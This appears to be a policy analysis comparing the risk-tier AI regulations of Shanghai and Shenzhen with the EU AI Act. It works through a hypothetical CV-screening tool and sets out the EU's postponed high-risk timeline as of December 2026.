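Shanghai adopted an AI regulation on 22 September 2022, about three weeks after Shenzhen, but its regulation took effect a month earlier, on 1 October. Like Shenzhen's, it promotes the local industry, divides AI products by risk and leaves the procedures to the city government. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI dating from June 2024, defines its categories in much more detail, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

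### Shanghai's list and compliance review

Article 65 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) places high-risk products and services "under list management and subject to compliance review". Shenzhen's Article 66 mentions neither a list nor a compliance review. For low- and medium-risk products and services, Shanghai uses disclosure beforehand and control afterwards.

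"List management" (清单式管理) could mean a list of uses, such as diagnosis or recruitment, or a register of individual products. A list of uses would let a firm check whether a planned product is covered before building it, whereas a register might only record what officials had already decided.

The review must follow the principles of necessity, legitimacy and controllability, and the Chinese text allows for other principles. These may be tests for the product, so that a reviewer could ask whether anyone needs it, or limits on the review itself, so that officials do not ask for more than they need. "Controllability" fits better as a test for the product.

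Shanghai's "control after release" (事后控制) sounds stronger than Shenzhen's "tracking" because it suggests that officials can step in. But Shanghai also presents its lighter model as a way to encourage trials, including trials of medium-risk products, while Shenzhen's Article 44 opens trials only to low-risk ones. Shanghai's departments may also draw up a list of minor violations that they will not punish.

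Unlike Shenzhen's, Shanghai's AI ethics committee is responsible for assessing the potential risks of AI in areas such as health and public safety. It could plausibly advise on what belongs on the high-risk list, although Article 65 does not give it that role.

A brief search found neither a published high-risk list nor the procedures that Article 65 calls for, though Shanghai may have issued them. The city has published a different list, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）* (2023), which names demonstration applications that it wants to spread. The first entry covers uses of large models in fields including finance, medicine and education. Some of these might also belong on a high-risk list, but here the city encourages them on the condition that they are safe and lawful.

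Shanghai's implementation plan of December 2024 likewise sets industrial targets for the end of 2025, such as computing power above 100 EFLOPS (10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second) and three to five incubators for large models. Judging by the published record, both cities have acted faster on the promotional parts of their regulations than on the risk tiers.

### The categories in the EU AI Act

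The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) distinguishes between the "provider", which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it in its work. The Act's risk categories overlap, so one system can fall under several sets of rules, although people often picture the Act as a pyramid of risk.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits practices including social scoring, harmful manipulation, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "digital omnibus", added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The provider of a general image generator can break these rules if such output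 is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. Most of the prohibitions in Shenzhen's Article 72 describe harms in broad terms, so they may cover more, but a firm would find it harder to tell in advance what they prohibit.

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. The first applies when the AI is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third-party assessment of the product. Software that reads chest scans, for example, would usually be covered as a medical device. The omnibus narrowed this category by excluding components that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

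The second way is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

A provider can argue that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment, register the system and show the document to the authorities on request. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

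Article 50 sets transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. Only the first of these duties would normally apply to the shop's customer-service chatbot.

General-purpose models, which can serve many different applications, have separate rules in Articles 51 to 55 of the EU AI Act. Their providers must document the model, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. Shenzhen's Article 66 covers only applications, so it has no counterpart to these rules.

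The Act imposes almost no duties for systems outside all these categories, apart from a general one to support staff's understanding of AI. Shenzhen's lower tier is wider on paper. It would subject even a spam filter to prior disclosure and after-the-fact tracking, though it seems unlikely that the city intends this.

### Shenzhen and the EU point by point

| Point | Shenzhen regulation | EU AI Act |
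|---|---|---|
| Who classifies | Not stated; presumably the city government and its departments | The provider first; authorities can overrule it |
| Definition of high risk | None | Certain Annex I products and Annex III uses, with exceptions |
| Duties before release | Ex ante assessment, with no stated content | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security |
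| Duties after release | Risk warning, with no stated procedure | Monitoring, incident reports and corrections by the provider; separate duties for deployers |
| Who assesses conformity | Not stated | The provider for most Annex III uses; often an outside body for Annex I products |
| Registration | None | Public EU database for most Annex III systems |
| Penalties | No fines of its own; Article 72 refers to other laws | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
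| Territorial reach | Not stated; presumably the city | Includes foreign firms that sell in the EU or whose systems' output people use there |

One advantage of Shenzhen's vagueness is that officials could treat a dangerous new use of AI as high-risk at once. In the EU, a use that neither annex covers is not high-risk until the Commission amends Annex III to include it. Shenzhen's officials could also take account of the number of people affected, whereas a recruitment tool is high-risk under Annex III however many employers use it.

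This flexibility helps officials more than firms. A firm in Shenzhen would have to ask officials which category it falls into, whereas a provider in the EU can usually work this out from the text of the AI Act.

The EU checks self-classification by requiring providers to record their reasons and register the systems they have exempted, and by making them liable to fines. Shenzhen could do the same if it let firms grade themselves under the draft national standard.

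### A tool that screens job applicants

Suppose a Shenzhen company develops software that reads CVs, scores the applicants and gives the recruiter a ranked list. It sells the software to employers in Shenzhen and in Germany.

The EU AI Act applies to the German sales even though the company is in China. It might also apply to a company that sells only outside the EU. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a law firm's briefing, notes that a US or UK company may be directly subject to the rules if its tool assesses candidates based in the EU. The Shenzhen regulation has no article on territorial reach. Its tiers apply to "applications", so the place of use probably matters more than the place of development, but this is an inference.

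The company must then check the prohibitions. If the software also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the ban on emotion recognition at work could block the feature. Article 72 does not specifically ban this technique.

**Classification.** Annex III includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, and the European Commission's *Employment* gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example. The exceptions would not help, because scoring people from their CVs very likely counts as profiling. The Commission rules out the exceptions in a similar example because the system directly affects which candidates reach employers. Having a recruiter take the final decision makes little difference. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, another law firm's briefing, the Commission's draft guidance clearly states that human involvement alone does not change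 the classification.

Under Article 66, Shenzhen officials could classify the same software as high-risk because it affects people's livelihoods, or as medium-risk because a recruiter checks the list.

**Preparation and assessment.** For Germany, the company must manage the tool's risks and examine its training data. Software trained on past hiring decisions that favored men, for example, might learn the same preference. The omnibus allows the company to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias under strict conditions. The company must also write technical documentation and instructions, build logging into the software, test its accuracy and security, and design it so that a recruiter can understand and override the ranking.

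The company then assesses its own work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for employment systems, with no role for a notified body (an approved outside assessor). Under the procedure in the firm's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the company verifies its quality management system, checks the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that the development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers itself and the software in the EU database.

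Shenzhen's text does not specify who should assess the company's software or what would count as passing. The EU procedure weakens the argument that, since Article 72 already requires self-assessment, Article 66 must mean an outside assessor. A high-risk tier can rely on self-assessment and still add something if it sets criteria and makes firms keep records that an authority can inspect.

**Use by employers.** The German employer must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants it is using the system. A public employer must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision.

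Shenzhen's duty to explain algorithms, in Article 71, probably covers hiring by a government office but may not cover hiring by a private company.

The ban on discrimination in Article 72 has a more awkward gap because it protects "users", and the user of screening software is the recruiter, not the applicant. A regulator could read the word broadly, but a company could reasonably disagree. The article also does not mention age. By contrast, Article 69 of Shanghai's regulation forbids employers to set discriminatory conditions when they use AI to help with recruitment or promotion. Applicants in Shenzhen also have some protection under national law, since the Personal Information Protection Law requires organizations to assess the impact before they use personal data for automated decisions.

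After selling the software in the EU, the company must monitor it, correct faults and report serious incidents, which can include breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. A national authority normally supervises the company, but the Commission's AI Office does so if the software runs on a general-purpose model that the same company or corporate group developed. In Shenzhen, the risk warning system would cover the software if officials had put it in the high-risk tier, but Article 66 does not require the company to report anything.

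### The EU's high-risk rules in December 2026

The company does not have to complete most of these EU steps yet, because the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The EU published the omnibus on 24 July 2026, nine days before many of those rules were due to apply. The general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
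| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| New bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus postponed the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone the provisions on conformity assessment and registration, which are in another part of the Act, but these probably have no practical effect yet because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

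A company that lawfully sells the first copy of a system before 2 December 2027 can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives firms a reason to release products early and then leave the design unchanged, which is a strange incentive for a safety law. Frequent software updates may limit the effect, depending on which changes count as significant.

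The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because technical standards and other guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Article 6 set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the Commission's guidance on classification, but the *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft that summer, with a consultation open until 23 July. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted them.

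Harmonized standards would give firms a practical way to comply, because a firm that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements once the EU publishes the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explained in July that the later dates would give the standards committee time to publish the standards. Their status in December is also unclear.

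The EU's tiers are therefore only partly working, though they are further along than Shenzhen's principle. The EU's prohibitions, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models already apply, while no comparable city rules under Article 66 have come to light. But neither law currently requires the company to put its screening software through a defined high-risk assessment. For the high-risk tier, the EU is ahead only in having a published classification, detailed duties and a date for applying them, which it has already moved once.

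That lead is still valuable because the company can start checking its training data and estimating the cost of compliance now, and a German employer can write the future requirements into a contract. Nobody can prepare in this way for Shenzhen's high-risk tier. The EU's experience also suggests that the Article 66 measures would not be enough alone. Shenzhen would also need test methods and officials able to judge the results, and the EU found both difficult to arrange even with a detailed law.

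### A shared approach with different purposes

The Shenzhen regulation and the EU AI Act are similar mostly in principle. Both vary their requirements with risk, consider how people use a system, and focus pre-release scrutiny on the more dangerous applications. But the EU AI Act sets conditions for selling and using products, while most of the Shenzhen regulation is about developing the AI industry.

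The legal scholar Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. Shenzhen's regulation is also binding law, but its tiers do not yet give firms specific duties, so it does not fit neatly into either group.

The EU AI Act also combines promotion with regulation. It aims to support innovation and the uptake of AI. By 2 August 2027, each member state must have at least one operational regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for developing and testing new systems.

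The difference in purpose is clearer in the rules on trials. Shenzhen reserves trials for low-risk products. The EU has special rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, with a testing plan and other safeguards, because those systems will later have to meet its requirements. A firm with a new diagnostic tool could in principle use the EU's procedure, but almost certainly not Shenzhen's Article 44.
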